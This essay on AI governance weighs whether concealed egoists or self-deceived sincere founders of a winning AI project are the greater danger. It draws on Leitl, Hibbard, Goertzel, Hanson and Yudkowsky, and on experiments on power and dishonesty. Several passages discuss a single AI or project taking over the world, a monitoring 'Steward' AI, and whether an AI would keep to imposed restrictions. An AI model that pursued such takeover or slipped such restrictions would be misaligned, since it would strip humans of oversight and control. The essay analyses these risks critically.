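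That count leaves out what the laboratory might prevent. If a project would raise humanity's chance of surviving by one percentage point, after allowing for its own risks, destroying it would mean 60 million more expected deaths. The dispute therefore depended on whether a given project added to the total danger or reduced it, and neither man had a way to measure that. Leitl's policy also had the fault he found in his opponents, because a person who bombs laboratories on his own judgement also decides for everyone else.

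Samantha Atkins thought an attitude based on so much fear was more poisonous than what Leitl feared. Brian Atkins, a director of SIAI, thought the debate was a waste of time because there were no "Turing Police", the agency that hunts illegal AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Leitl replied, "Perhaps there should be one." He asked SIAI to reconsider whether it would end up with what it was trying to build, especially if it used evolutionary algorithms, which breed programs by variation and selection. Brian Atkins said SIAI had no plans to use them.

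Leitl also said he was interested in molecular circuitry, a branch of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky asked, "Didn't you just say those labs should be nuked?" Leitl compared his field to recombinant DNA, which can treat a child's leukaemia or produce a weapon. The distinction between beneficial and dangerous work is reasonable, but Leitl relied on his own judgement to classify his work and would not let AI researchers do the same.

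### The "despot proxy"

By June 2002, Leitl was objecting more generally that humans were too limited to make decisions on this scale. He did not trust Yudkowsky or anybody else "who goes on two legs" to build a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky replied that he did not trust anyone's judgement either, which was why a Friendly AI had to be more than a proxy for its programmers. When Leitl repeated his objection, Yudkowsky wrote, "Okay, turn the problem over to a Friendly AI." But a human would still have to build that AI, and everyone else would have to trust that he had built the one he described.

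Leitl charged that a very small group would put "whatever they think is consensus at the time" into an AI and enforce it on the world through "a despot proxy". Yudkowsky said this grossly contradicted SIAI's "declared intentions". Under that plan, the programmers would serve only as sample humans. The AI would learn how people arrive at their moral views instead of copying the views, and if Leitl was saner than Yudkowsky, it would have no special reason to listen to Yudkowsky. If SIAI could build such a machine, the charge would fail. But a concealed egoist would declare the same intentions, so those intentions could not reassure Leitl about what a group would build.

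Leitl and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether absolute enforcement is wrong in itself. Leitl thought it was "intrinsically evil", whatever the enforcer's character. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He saw no moral difference between a machine that makes a gun fail when someone points it at him and a state that threatens the gunman with life in prison, except that the machine works better and does not need to punish anyone. But he agreed with Leitl that it would be entirely evil for a machine to alter people's planning so that they could not even think of the crime.

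Yudkowsky's example is fair but limited, since few people would object to losing the freedom to shoot him. People living under an unbeatable machine could change its rules only if it let them, whereas citizens can campaign against a prison sentence they dislike. Leitl worried that enforcing a fixed consensus would lead to stagnation, and that the world would lose a lot of choice once a single AI was in charge. Yudkowsky answered that he would have more choices under a Friendly AI than in present society. He also insisted that humans should not decide whether to have a single ruling intelligence, and that he would exert no undue influence over the decision. Leitl replied that anyone who makes the entity that decides has already made a decision.

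Leitl wanted to ban research into AI that could improve itself without limit, and he regarded enforcement as a separate issue for later. Yudkowsky considered enforcement "the crux of the entire issue" and suggested that they might as well vote to ban all existential risks. He argued that trying to slow research would hold back nonprofits and universities before companies, companies before the military, and liberal democracies before rogue states. He repeatedly asked Leitl for a concrete alternative.

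Leitl admitted that he had no specific scenario. He hoped to block the dangerous paths while people moved from biological bodies to faster hardware, which would let them keep up. According to Yudkowsky, Leitl once sketched a plan in an online chat in which a small group of uploaded people would refrain from enhancing themselves, scan a few million others, store them around the Solar System, and only then let everyone begin enhancing themselves. Leitl later called this just a sample scenario. The plan would have required the world to trust a few newly uploaded people.

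Leitl did not need an alternative to withhold his consent, just as a patient can refuse a dangerous operation without proposing a better one. Whether refusal is wise depends on how ill the patient is. Yudkowsky thought refusing meant dying, because he believed that humanity would either go through a successful Singularity or become extinct. Leitl did not accept that everyone was doomed, and he thought the burden of proof lay with the person who wanted to change all the rules. He also expected a self-improving AI to destroy life by default. Yudkowsky denied that someone clever enough to build one would probably get it wrong, but within months he decided that he had got it wrong himself in 1997.

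### Hibbard's regulation

Bill Hibbard wanted to control AI by law, and unlike Leitl he had thought about how to enforce it. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he wrote that history "vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". But he was fairly optimistic about the individuals who would make the breakthroughs. He expected many of them to want AI to serve the broad human interest, but did not think they would keep control of it. Rich organisations would read their published work, hire them or buy their ideas, and a government might simply seize the research, as had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and their owners would choose the AIs' values, with companies choosing profit and governments choosing political and military power.

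If Hibbard was right, donors cannot rely on a founder's character, because even a sincere founder may end up working for, or selling to, people who are not sincere. Hibbard also noted that SIAI's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous standards, and left the programmers or the AI to decide what they meant. A rich organisation could define these words to suit itself and build an AI that served its own narrow interests. A concealed egoist could also use his compliance with the guidelines to help hide his motives.

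On 26 May 2003, Hibbard told SL4 that there were three possible policies for AI: prohibit it, leave it alone or regulate it. He thought prohibition was technically impossible, because people would build outlaw AIs, and politically unlikely, because they would want the benefits. He did not think the public would tolerate unregulated AI once machines began to surprise people, any more than it would tolerate unregulated nuclear power. He argued that powerful institutions would have motives to build unsafe AIs, and that even well-meaning ones "may fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives".

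A company that cuts its testing short to meet a launch date has a mildly selfish motive, even if nobody there has lied. This is a more ordinary danger than a founder who plots for years. If small temptations like this are enough to cause a disaster, the case for an outside check hardly depends on how many developers hide selfish aims.

SIAI asked Hibbard for an enforceable rule, and he wrote a draft regulation for safe AI and a clarification of it. The system he defended on SL4 included an agency to monitor development. Designers would have to show the agency that their machines were safe, as makers of other dangerous products do. It would regulate what an AI is rewarded for as it learns, and the permitted reward would be human happiness, which the machine could recognise from people's faces, voices and body language. Hibbard did not want any of this to begin until a project achieved a breakthrough,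 because he thought regulating early experiments would be counterproductive.

He doubted that law-abiding projects would lose to secret ones. A secret project would have to hide its computers, designers and network access, and in an open society someone would probably talk. The government could also run its own safe AI project with far more resources than any outlaw. He compared its possible budget with what the United States then spent on defence, 400 billion dollars, and total federal spending of 2.3 trillion. He admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem", but hoped that the democracies would be rich and cooperative enough to finish first.

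His argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that years or decades would pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He granted that regulation would be too late if the Singularity came too quickly for the public to react. The second is that the probability of unsafe AI without regulation was, by his estimate, close to 1.0. If he was right, even clumsy regulation would be worth trying, since there would be almost nothing to lose. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's view that a Sysop had at least a 30% chance of working would have much more reason to fear a bad law.

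Hibbard later wrote that SIAI's "contempt for the democratic process" stood out in the debate, and he attributed it to contempt for the general public. It reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He found it ironic that movements claiming to serve humanity despise ordinary humans, and thought that such movements always cause misery when they gain power.

Some evidence supports the charge. Yudkowsky had proposed evading any regulation that passed, and he expected Congress to produce rules that were "completely unworkable". But he was at least as critical of review boards of distinguished elderly scientists, and he wanted an AI that would give the public's interests the same weight as his own. He seems to have respected people's interests much more than their judgement. Hibbard wanted the public's judgement to count, so a promise to look after its interests would not meet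 his demand.

### Whether anyone could check

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for opposing regulation in section 6.2 of *Creating Friendly AI*, two years before Hibbard's critique. He expected a committee to enforce whatever theory it found most plausible. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory feature involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", because people imagined an AI as a rebellious creature that needed restraining. He thought such rules would outlaw the features that made an AI safe, because those features would look like loopholes to anyone who imagined AI this way.

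He accepted that a review board could do some good without understanding Friendly AI better than the average researcher. It would need to understand more than the least competent of the leading projects, and the good it did with those projects would have to outweigh the harm it did to the rest. Suppose that without the board, careful projects have a 40% chance of ending in disaster and careless ones have a 90% chance, and that the board's rules would bring every project to 60%. If every project is equally likely to finish first, the board reduces the risk only when more than two-fifths of them are careless.

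This way of judging a board is based only on competence. A project run by a brilliant founder who wants the AI for himself would count as careful, yet that might be where a board is most useful. Its members could ask who would control the finished AI without understanding the founder's theory better than he does.

Yudkowsky's most important argument was that inspectors could confirm, with some difficulty, that a project had included certain design features, but not that its programmers had avoided rationalising when they explained their values to the AI. He compared this to a law requiring well-organised code, under which programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked well organised. He did not believe anyone could write a law that courts could enforce objectively and that would guarantee a Friendly AI.

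If a court could not find out whether the programmers were fooling themselves, a donor has little chance of finding out whether they are fooling him. A court can demand documents and question people under oath, while a donor has a website and perhaps a few conversations, and the rest of humanity has even less. This makes it harder for any developer to justify asking for trust. The difficulty helps a developer only because nobody can prove he is failing, and it helps dishonest developers as much as honest ones.

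Yudkowsky preferred informal pressure from people who could judge freely how well a project was doing. Goertzel had already described a weakness in that approach, in a book excerpt that Brian Atkins forwarded to Leitl in October 2000. The excerpt discussed societies of AI programs in which a selfish member could take advantage of compassionate ones. Goertzel suggested that the compassionate programs refuse to deal with the selfish ones, but he expected the selfish ones to learn which signs the others looked for and fake them. Some innocent programs would also look selfish and suffer for it. Donors and colleagues face the same problem when they try to judge whether a founder is selfish.

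Yudkowsky also expected a great deal of the law. A law on AI might be worth having if it stopped some bad projects, just as driving tests are worth having though they do not guarantee safe drivers. A regulator could require a project to declare its computers and could forbid contracts that promise the founder private use of the machine. A determined egoist might still hide his plans in the code, but he would have to deceive more people and would have more to explain if one of them talked.

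Hibbard's scheme has a similar difficulty. He put the burden of proof on the designers. If nobody can prove that an AI is safe, no design can pass, and his regulation becomes the prohibition he considered impossible. He avoided this conclusion because he thought an AI's safety depended mainly on the values it was rewarded for satisfying, which a regulator could inspect.

*Creating Friendly AI* argued against an outright ban on AI, using a version of the argument that Leitl later heard. People who say that "we" should give up AI assume a unity that humanity does not have. As computers improved, AI would come within reach of nations that ignored the ban, then smaller factions, and finally a lone hacker. Yudkowsky thought that a ban would stop researchers from spreading the theory of Friendly AI, drive every project into secrecy, and hand the lead to people who were less likely to care about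 safety. A ban would also favour people who are good at concealment, which is a problem for anyone whose main fear is a concealed egoist.

Yudkowsky suspected that bans appealed to people who could not accept any risk. They might reject a careful project with a definite 20% risk of extinction and prefer a ban with a supposed 5% chance of escaping all risk and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk. The ban's overall risk would be 85.5%. These figures are only an illustration, and they favour his argument because he gave the careful project a risk of 20%. If the project's risk were also 90%, the ban would be slightly safer.

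Yudkowsky eventually came to think the careful project was hopeless. *Time* published an article by him in 2023. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All*, a post about the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his warning that everyone will die, including children "who did not choose this". One commenter took him to be asking governments to commit in advance to military strikes on any country that allowed the construction of powerful AI, even a nuclear power. On that reading, his position was close to Leitl's policy of 2000, except that governments would do the bombing. His stated reason, that "we are not ready", would apply even if every developer had altruistic motives.

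### Goertzel's steward

Goertzel said in 2000 that he was not greatly worried about an AI turning evil by itself, but did worry about "evil humans using AI in evil ways". In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) considered who should steer a "Transcension", his term for any fundamental transformation of mind and life through technology, whether fast or slow. He saw two serious options.

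Goertzel considered two options. One was to let an AI improve itself freely, guided by the aim of increasing happiness, growth and choice. The other was to build a "Singularity Steward", an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans and designed to stay as it was. The Steward would watch the world for dangerous research, perhaps by scanning people's brains, and would work slowly on advanced technologies with selected scientists. It would permit a Transcension only if it and the vast majority of humans agreed. Goertzel tentatively preferred the self-improving AI, but he thought the Steward might prove better if nobody could soon work out what repeated self-improvement would do.

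The Steward would give the public the veto that Hibbard and Leitl wanted, but somebody would have to build the Steward first. Goertzel thought the most likely builder was a power bloc pursuing its own interests. He hoped that the world's political systems might become more rational, or that "a relatively small group of individuals" with good ethical goals would build it, such as an international team of scientists or a group within the United Nations. Leitl would have seen this as the same arrangement he objected to in SIAI, though with a larger group.

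Goertzel thought the public would accept a Transcension more readily if developers guaranteed that everyone could go on living on Earth as before, but he doubted that anyone could honestly promise this. Developers could therefore lie, try to persuade people that the rewards justified the risk, or go ahead against most people's will. He considered persuasion the most ethical option and was hopeful about it because people had eventually embraced nearly all technologies. He planned to study AIs below human level, present the findings to humanity, run an education programme, and then build self-improving AI quickly if the dangers seemed acceptable.

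He left open who would decide whether they were. He did not want "a single human being or tiny research team" to choose the principles for the transition, but he was not sure that Hibbard's American-style democracy was the best method, and he left discussion of alternatives to another essay. He thought that most people regard belief in God as a good part of human nature, yet he considered it his ethical responsibility to keep that belief out of any AI. He conceded that such a judgement might seem "bizarrely egomaniacal". Nothing in this suggests a selfish motive, but although he sincerely wanted broad consultation, he had already overruled the majority on a question that many of them consider the most important there is.

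### Hanson and the ring of power

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), based on posts from late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over what a project with a decisive lead would owe to everyone else. Hanson separated "project friendliness", or how the winners of a race treat the losers, from "product friendliness", or whether the machines cooperate with their makers. A selfish founder threatens project friendliness. When Hanson asked which mattered more, Yudkowsky chose product friendliness without hesitation.

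Hanson suggested that rival projects could guard against a selfish winner by merging, sharing information or buying shares in each other. He described the board game *Imperial*, in which the players are bankers who can respond to a hostile country by buying control of it. With such arrangements, nobody needs to know what a founder privately wants, because his rivals will profit if he wins. However, this depends on his honouring the shares after he has won. Yudkowsky thought that AI progress included sudden jumps, so even a project that had been trading its discoveries might make one more, stop trading and take over the world.

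Hanson argued that a team that announced it was building an AI to take over the world was making "a declaration of total war on the rest of the world". Yudkowsky objected that he had not stabbed anyone and that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson answered that a human stepping on an ant may not think of it as war, but could be badly hurt if he showed his intention and had greatly underestimated what the ant could do in return. If an AI could not take over easily, announcing the plan might start a serious conflict for nothing.

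This gives even an honest project a reason for secrecy. Hanson pointed out that if an AI needed two years to become all-powerful and was visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". An altruist who expects outsiders to attack him will therefore hide much of what an egoist would hide, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell the two apart.

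Hanson also suspected that the creators of an all-powerful AI would probably tell it to love "themselves, their descendants, their associates, and their values". Yudkowsky replied on 11 December that the good guys do not put their own values into a Friendly AI, which would work from what the whole human species would want on reflection. Hanson thought this was still one man's choice of what the AI should love, and that although it might be a superior choice, many people would see the attempt to impose it as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who voluntarily divides a pie into equal shares, and said such a person is not on the same moral level as someone who takes it all. He was right about the moral difference, but people sharing a pie can see whether the shares are equal, while people outside an AI project would have to take its leader's word for what he intended.

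In "Not Taking Over the World" (15 December 2008), Yudkowsky wrote that in a hard takeoff, a developer with enough skill to specify an AI's goals precisely would have trouble avoiding taking over the world. He asked Hanson to imagine being handed unlimited power. If Hanson did nothing with it, Yudkowsky argued, he would be choosing to leave sick and poor people as they were, and if he left the decision to others, he would be responsible for what they did. Yudkowsky respected one reason for inaction, which was that a person did not trust himself to avoid destroying the world.

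He also argued that unlimited power takes away a ruler's usual excuses. A ruler who cannot lose has no need to crush his enemies or watch his subjects for signs of rebellion, and if he still does, he is "simply a tyrant who enjoys power". Unlimited power would therefore expose a concealed egoist, who could no longer claim that his privileges were necessary, but only after he had won and nobody could do anything about it.

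Hanson replied with a story about a dozen people standing around a ring of power on a pedestal. Whoever takes the ring becomes invincible. If he believed that the group could not make a deal and that someone was about to grab the ring, he would grab it himself if he thought he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might consider this an act of war and kill him before he reached it.

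Hanson, who had been criticising Yudkowsky's plan, answered honestly, and his answer shows why good intentions do so little to reassure bystanders. Most people probably think they would use such a ring better than a stranger would. If all twelve follow Hanson's rule, most of them will reach for the ring, and an egoist will reach for it regardless. A bystander cannot tell which of them mean well.

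Yudkowsky complained that he had asked what Hanson would do with the ring, not whether he would take it. Hanson said he would think very carefully, find out whom to ask for advice, and make "no sudden moves". He did not object to people planning for such power, but he thought it unlikely to appear and asked whether they could put off the question until it did. They probably could in a slow takeoff, but in a hard takeoff whoever had built the AI would already hold the ring by then.

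## The case that sincere founders are the greater danger

Hanson would have taken the ring because he trusted himself more than the others who wanted it. Lee Daniel Crocker had less confidence in himself. On 25 March 1999, when Yudkowsky suggested that a large organisation would prefer an altruist like Crocker for its first upload, Crocker answered, "I wouldn't trust me if I were them." If he was right about himself, a founder who sincerely believes in his own altruism can also turn selfish once he has enough power. Such founders may be the greater danger because there may be many more of them than concealed egoists.

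### Crocker's doubt and Lorrey's remedy

Crocker tolerated people whose goals he thought mildly evil because he valued intellectual competition and hoped to reform them. He also believed that nobody could yet prove moral norms by reason, so people who disagreed with him were a useful check on his own views. A superintelligence might outgrow these reasons for tolerance, since it would find little competition among humans and might decide that it had proved its norms.

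Yudkowsky later explained in *Creating Friendly AI* why an attitude like Crocker's might not last. Even a mind that ultimately wants to exterminate humanity has reason to get along with its approximate equals. But an AI would have friendship that continues after it stops being useful only if programmers put it there. Yudkowsky thought that humans had evolved some of this lasting friendship, partly because people prefer allies who will not desert them. Crocker may therefore have been too hard on himself, since his loyalties might have outlasted his need for other people, but he had no way to find out in advance.

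Lorrey thought that integrity and trust would be a bigger obstacle to reaching the Singularity than technology. He wanted to test whether candidates for uploading would keep a promise to do no harm after humanity had lost the power to punish them, and to choose people whose identity was bound up with their integrity. He also proposed that the first uploads accept hard-wired restrictions, like the laws of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, until about 10,000 people had been uploaded.

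The waiting period would solve part of Crocker's problem, because he would soon be living among thousands of equals whose cooperation he needed. But it would protect the uploads from each other much better than it protected everyone else. Ten thousand people were about one in 600,000 of the world's population, and they could agree to use the atoms in everyone else's bodies for something they valued more. They would also be wealthier than most people if Lorrey was right. He had told den Otter earlier that day that the first uploads would be expensive, and he expected those who could afford it to follow the test subjects.

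The AI would also have to obey the restrictions. In November 1999, another contributor to the Extropians list pointed out that Asimov's robots cannot break their laws, whereas humans only tend not to murder each other, and many still do. He thought programmers could probably give a mind a tendency to obey, but not a very strong one.

The question in Lorrey's character test is the right one, but candidates can answer only with what they believe about themselves. Crocker, who had examined his motives, would fail, while someone with the same motives who had never examined them would pass by sincerely promising to do no harm.

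Yudkowsky had said much the same about human minds in the message Crocker was answering. He would not trust any human, and would trust an AI he had designed over himself, because he could read its source code. A little over two hours later, he told Crocker that neither of them belonged on a list of people who should never be uploaded. He wrote that neither would do anything irrevocable until they were intelligent enough to have reached the same truth from any starting point. This is reassuring only if very intelligent minds do reach the same truth, and if both men still wanted to wait once they had the power to act. Yudkowsky was worried that an early transhuman might run amok, but he had in mind den Otter and another list member, Bryan Moss.

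By December Yudkowsky had thought of a role that gave him less power. He offered to put den Otter's whole group through the uploading machinery, start them all at the same time and walk away. Alternatively, they could upload him without upgrading him, and he would act as a judge while they advanced together. Den Otter replied that real altruism involves sacrifice, and that Yudkowsky would be giving up nothing he wanted. The group had a more practical reason to hesitate, because their lives would depend on Yudkowsky still wanting to walk away once he was at the controls.

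### How honest belief can serve selfish ends

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, that natural selection might favour self-deception because it helps people deceive others. Von Hippel and Trivers developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). A conscious liar may give himself away and has to keep track of both the truth and his story. A person who believes his own story avoids both problems. He can also show more confidence than the facts justify, which makes him more persuasive, and other people may punish him less if they discover the truth.

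Von Hippel and Trivers argue that a person can deceive himself because the mind is divided, for example between conscious and unconscious memories or attitudes. A founder could sincerely believe he is indifferent to power while an unconscious liking for it affects what he does.

Yudkowsky gave an example of how such a trait might spread. He imagined four equally competent people who want to be chief of a tribe twenty thousand years ago:

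| Candidate | Real motive | What the candidate tells the tribe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The perks | Wants the perks | Nobody has a reason to support him |
| Second | The good of the tribe | Expects to do as well as anyone else | Honest, but has no campaign promise |
| Third | The good of the tribe | Expects to do far better than the others | Wrong about himself, but honest and persuasive |
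| Fourth | The perks | Expects to do better than the others | Lying, to people who have evolved to detect lies |

The first candidate is an open egoist like den Otter, and the fourth is a concealed egoist. The third gathers the most supporters, so over many generations people would inherit a tendency to seek status while honestly believing that their motives were altruistic. On this account, a community that is good at catching liars will tend to promote people who fool themselves.

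The argument is weaker if people are bad at detecting lies, because the fourth candidate then does as well as the third. It is also about a small tribe whose members watched each other every day, whereas most of a modern founder's supporters know him from interviews and documents. It explains why such a bias might exist, but not how strong it is in any particular person. Yudkowsky himself wrote about human altruists committed to resisting the bias.

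In everyday life the bias may work through ordinary reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe a person who favours a conclusion because of something like self-interest, which then biases how he searches for justifications and assesses them. A founder who would grow rich if his project moved faster might scrutinise every argument for delay but accept the first decent argument for speed. He would have no secret plan, and his emails would show him being persuaded by reasons.

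### "Corrupted hardware"

In October 2008, Yudkowsky used this theory to explain why power corrupts. He imagined a young revolutionary who honestly believes that the old chiefs are corrupt and that the tribe needs him. Once in charge, he enjoys power, and although he never planned it, it seems only fair to him that he should have more wives and his children more food. His ancestors behaved the same way and left more descendants, so he inherited both the idealism and the taste for power.

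Yudkowsky reported feeling a mild version of this himself. After a journalist wrote an unfair article about him, he was drafting his own account when he realised that he could tell only his side of the story and make the journalist look bad, and that nobody would stop him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure that he spent a few minutes fighting down. He concluded that people can resist the temptation, but that someone who has done so should look for ways to avoid unchecked power rather than decide he is now safe to hold it.

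Yudkowsky drew a practical rule from this in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). One of its epigraphs is from Justin Corwin, whose motives he had questioned four years earlier: "I think of myself as running on hostile hardware." If human brains are biased in this way, a person's feeling that he ought to seize power for everyone's good is poor evidence that he should. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that, for the good of the tribe, nobody should cheat to seize power even when it would benefit the tribe. He kept "even when it would" rather than "even when it seems" because people would reply to the second wording that in their case it didn't just seem so.

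He did not apply the rule to a well-designed AI because, as he had told den Otter in 2000, an AI has no evolved tendency to be corrupted by power. Even among humans, the rule forbids only cheating, so a founder who raises money legally, wins the race to build the first superintelligence and then finds himself in control has not broken it.

One commenter told Yudkowsky to define "corrupt" and then think hard about whether powerful people are more corrupt than others. Another reader suggested that many tyrants held harmful ideals from the beginning and never betrayed them. A founder like that would cause harm by doing what he had always said he would do.

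Yudkowsky returned to the subject six days later in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008). People had been advising him to lie about the intelligence explosion to win more support, for the greater good. He thought they had no idea of the risks. In his view, liars have to protect a lie from every truth that might expose it, and the penalty can be far larger than they calculated. Self-deception is worse, because a person who no longer knows the truth cannot even guess how large the penalty might be.

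He anticipated the reply that a sensible person could allow for his own bias and redo the calculation, and answered that the same biased brain would do the new calculation. He had also noticed that people who thought they had outgrown their ethics always wanted laxer rules.

Yet Yudkowsky would not call the rules absolute. In 1944, Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry carrying heavy water for the German atomic programme. A watchman found them but let them stay because he believed they were fleeing the Gestapo. The saboteur Knut Haukelid considered warning him but decided that this might endanger the mission. They sank the ferry, killing eighteen people. Yudkowsky could not say a word against Haukelid's decision. A founder who believes he is racing a reckless rival to superintelligence will easily see himself in Haukelid's position.

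### Selfishness "halfway on purpose"

*Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose* combines these ideas with the possibility of a decisive lead. It grants that anyone who destroys the Earth will probably do so by mistake, but argues that whoever controls an AI that can stop all rivals could still use it to benefit himself, and perhaps his relatives, at everyone else's expense.

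The writer mainly argues that evolution gives people conditional rules. A tendency to exploit others is useful only when one can get away with it, and someone who can't gains nothing by knowing he has the tendency. Most soldiers who commit atrocities in wartime probably seemed normal at home, and would have sincerely denied that they could do such things. A developer's resolution today to be very careful with unlimited power is "no assurance of anything", because he makes it before the rule has taken effect. The writer thought the same was true of himself, and did not want to find out what he would do with unlimited power.

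His evidence is weaker than his argument. He cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give someone what they believed were painful electric shocks. The participants were following orders and had nothing to gain, so they were in almost the opposite position to a founder with unlimited power. A commenter added that a fairly large proportion had refused. He also cited the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier found that the experimenters had coached the guards. Wartime atrocities are better evidence that decent people can change, but soldiers have comrades, commanders and enemies pushing them towards cruelty.

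If the conditional rule exists, it should also operate on a smaller scale. A founder who can dismiss anyone, or whose board never opposes him, already has some people at his mercy, and how he treats them may be evidence of the rule. A concealed egoist might behave well at that stage because he is waiting for a larger prize, but a founder who is unaware of his own tendency has no reason to hide it.

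Commenters on the post doubted that everyone was equally likely to be corrupted by power. One asked whether power corrupts women, lifelong meditators, hopeless geeks, or people who have spent their careers studying the problem, and suggested that a group might be safer if its members had not sought power. The writer answered that anyone who sets out to build such an AI is by definition seeking power. He worried more about IBM, Google or the US Department of Defense than about SIAI, which he thought very unlikely to succeed, but he still called its plan "absolutely crazy". He thought rationality training was far from a sufficient safeguard.

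The most useful proposal in the discussion was to settle the AI's choices while its makers were still well-meaning, so that it wouldn't matter if power later changed them. The proposer also saw a problem with this, since a person coding the AI alone would already have great power. The writer suggested that the team might hand the final decision to somebody else. When a commenter asked why they would believe that anyone else would decide better, he admitted that they might not.

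### What the experiments found

Psychologists have tested parts of this argument. Bendahan, Zehnder, Pralong and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave some participants real power over other people's money. These leaders decided how much they and their followers received, and could pay themselves more by choosing options that left the group poorer overall. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders behaved more selfishly when they had more followers or more options to choose from. The second, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. The more honest leaders started out less corrupt, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This result counts against Lorrey's hope of finding people whose integrity would survive power.

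Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, studied 128 employees of a large international bank. Some answered seven questions about their work, and the others answered seven on unrelated topics such as watching television. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, with about $20 at stake on each toss. The employees asked about unrelated topics reported winning 51.6% of the time, which is consistent with honesty. Those asked about their work reported winning 58.2% of the time, about what we would expect if they had claimed a sixth of their losing tosses as wins.

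The same questions did not make students or employees in other industries more dishonest. But the evidence from the bank was not strong, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in thirty. *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the test with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and did not find the increase. The result may depend on the bank or the country. In any case, a person who reports tails as heads knows he is lying, so the experiment is about temptation, not self-deception.

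Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues studied something closer to self-deception in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of students read the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, predicted what a judge would award, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned which sides they were on before reading, compared with 6% when they learned afterwards. Each side predicted an award that favoured it even though the researchers paid for accurate predictions, so the students seem to have believed what suited them. This supports the proposal to fix an AI's goals early, but doing so may not remove the bias, because a founder knows from the beginning which side he is on.

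The popular claim that the rich behave worse than the poor is less well established. Hot Air's *Does power really corrupt?* (2016) reprints a magazine's account of research in Berkeley by the psychologist Dacher Keltner, who sent students to watch road junctions. Mercedes drivers were a quarter as likely to stop for pedestrians as drivers of beaten-up old cars, and four times as likely to cut in front of another car.

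*A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Schmukle and Egloff, 2015) tested whether findings like this held in much larger samples. It reported eight studies from several countries, the largest with more than 37,000 people. Higher-class people were more likely to volunteer and to give to charity, and gave a larger share of their income. Many of these results came from self-reports, which self-deceived people would exaggerate. However, higher-class people were also more trustworthy towards a stranger in an economic game with 1,421 players. None of the eight studies found the expected negative effect of higher class on prosocial behaviour. Wealth is not the same as power over others, so neither set of findings is much evidence about founders.

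In ordinary life, people who misuse power also risk losing it. Across five studies, Brion and Anderson (2013) found in *The loss of power* that powerful people tended to overestimate how strongly others were allied with them. Those who did so received fewer resources, were left out of alliances more often, and lost their power. A founder who misjudges his colleagues may lose his company in the same way, but not if he controls a superintelligence and no longer needs colleagues.

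The laboratory results support the modest conclusion that ordinary people become somewhat more selfish when they have more power, and judge fairness in their own favour. It is unclear how well this applies to founders. The bankers could win at most about $200, and none of the participants had power that nobody could take back. A founder has far more to gain, but he also has a reputation to protect and years to think. The experiments tested nothing close to unlimited power, so they can suggest only which way someone who had it might change.

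Founders are also not average people. Econlib (2015), an economics website, quotes the remark that people in power are about as likely to dislike power as a very tender-hearted person is to become whipping-master on a slave plantation. If selection explains most corruption, many corrupt leaders were selfish before they had power, as studies of psychopathic traits among executives might lead one to suspect. Those who knew they were selfish would have been concealed egoists.

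### Whether the cover story still matters

Sincere founders could cause most of the danger even if each of them were much safer than a liar. Suppose that 100 people might lead the decisive project, that ten are liars hiding selfish aims, and that 30% of the other ninety would turn selfish after winning. Twenty-seven of the 37 dangerous people would then be sincere. A perfect lie detector would exclude the ten liars but reduce the chance of choosing a dangerous leader only from 37% to 30%. If just 5% of the sincere people would turn selfish, the detector would be well worth having, because it would reduce the chance from 14.5% to 5%. With ten liars among the 100, sincere founders are the greater danger if more than about 11% of them would turn selfish. We cannot tell from the experiments whether the true figure is above or below that.

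Some remedies work on both kinds of founder. If several independent people have to approve any change to an AI's goals, what the founder wants or believes matters less. A sincere founder has a good reason to accept such a limit, because it would protect his mission if he changed. Crocker, who distrusted his future self, might have welcomed one. A founder who is sure of his own goodness may refuse it, as a liar would. Donors therefore cannot tell from a refusal which kind of founder he is, but they do learn that he will not accept protection against either danger.

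Other remedies depend on whether the founder knows he is lying. Penalties for fraud may deter a founder who does, and an employee may find proof of his real plans. Neither helps much against a founder who believes in his mission. He may listen to a friend who warns him that he is starting to make excuses, whereas a concealed egoist would use the same warning to learn which excuses to avoid.

Sincere and insincere founders also deserve different blame. A founder who hides selfish aims wrongs the people who trusted him even if his project fails, because they gave him money and years of work on false terms. A founder who deceived himself did not lie to them, though he may have been negligent in examining his own motives. But if the public readily forgives sincere people, ambitious founders have a reason not to look closely at why they want power. Von Hippel and Trivers list milder punishment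 as one advantage of self-deception.

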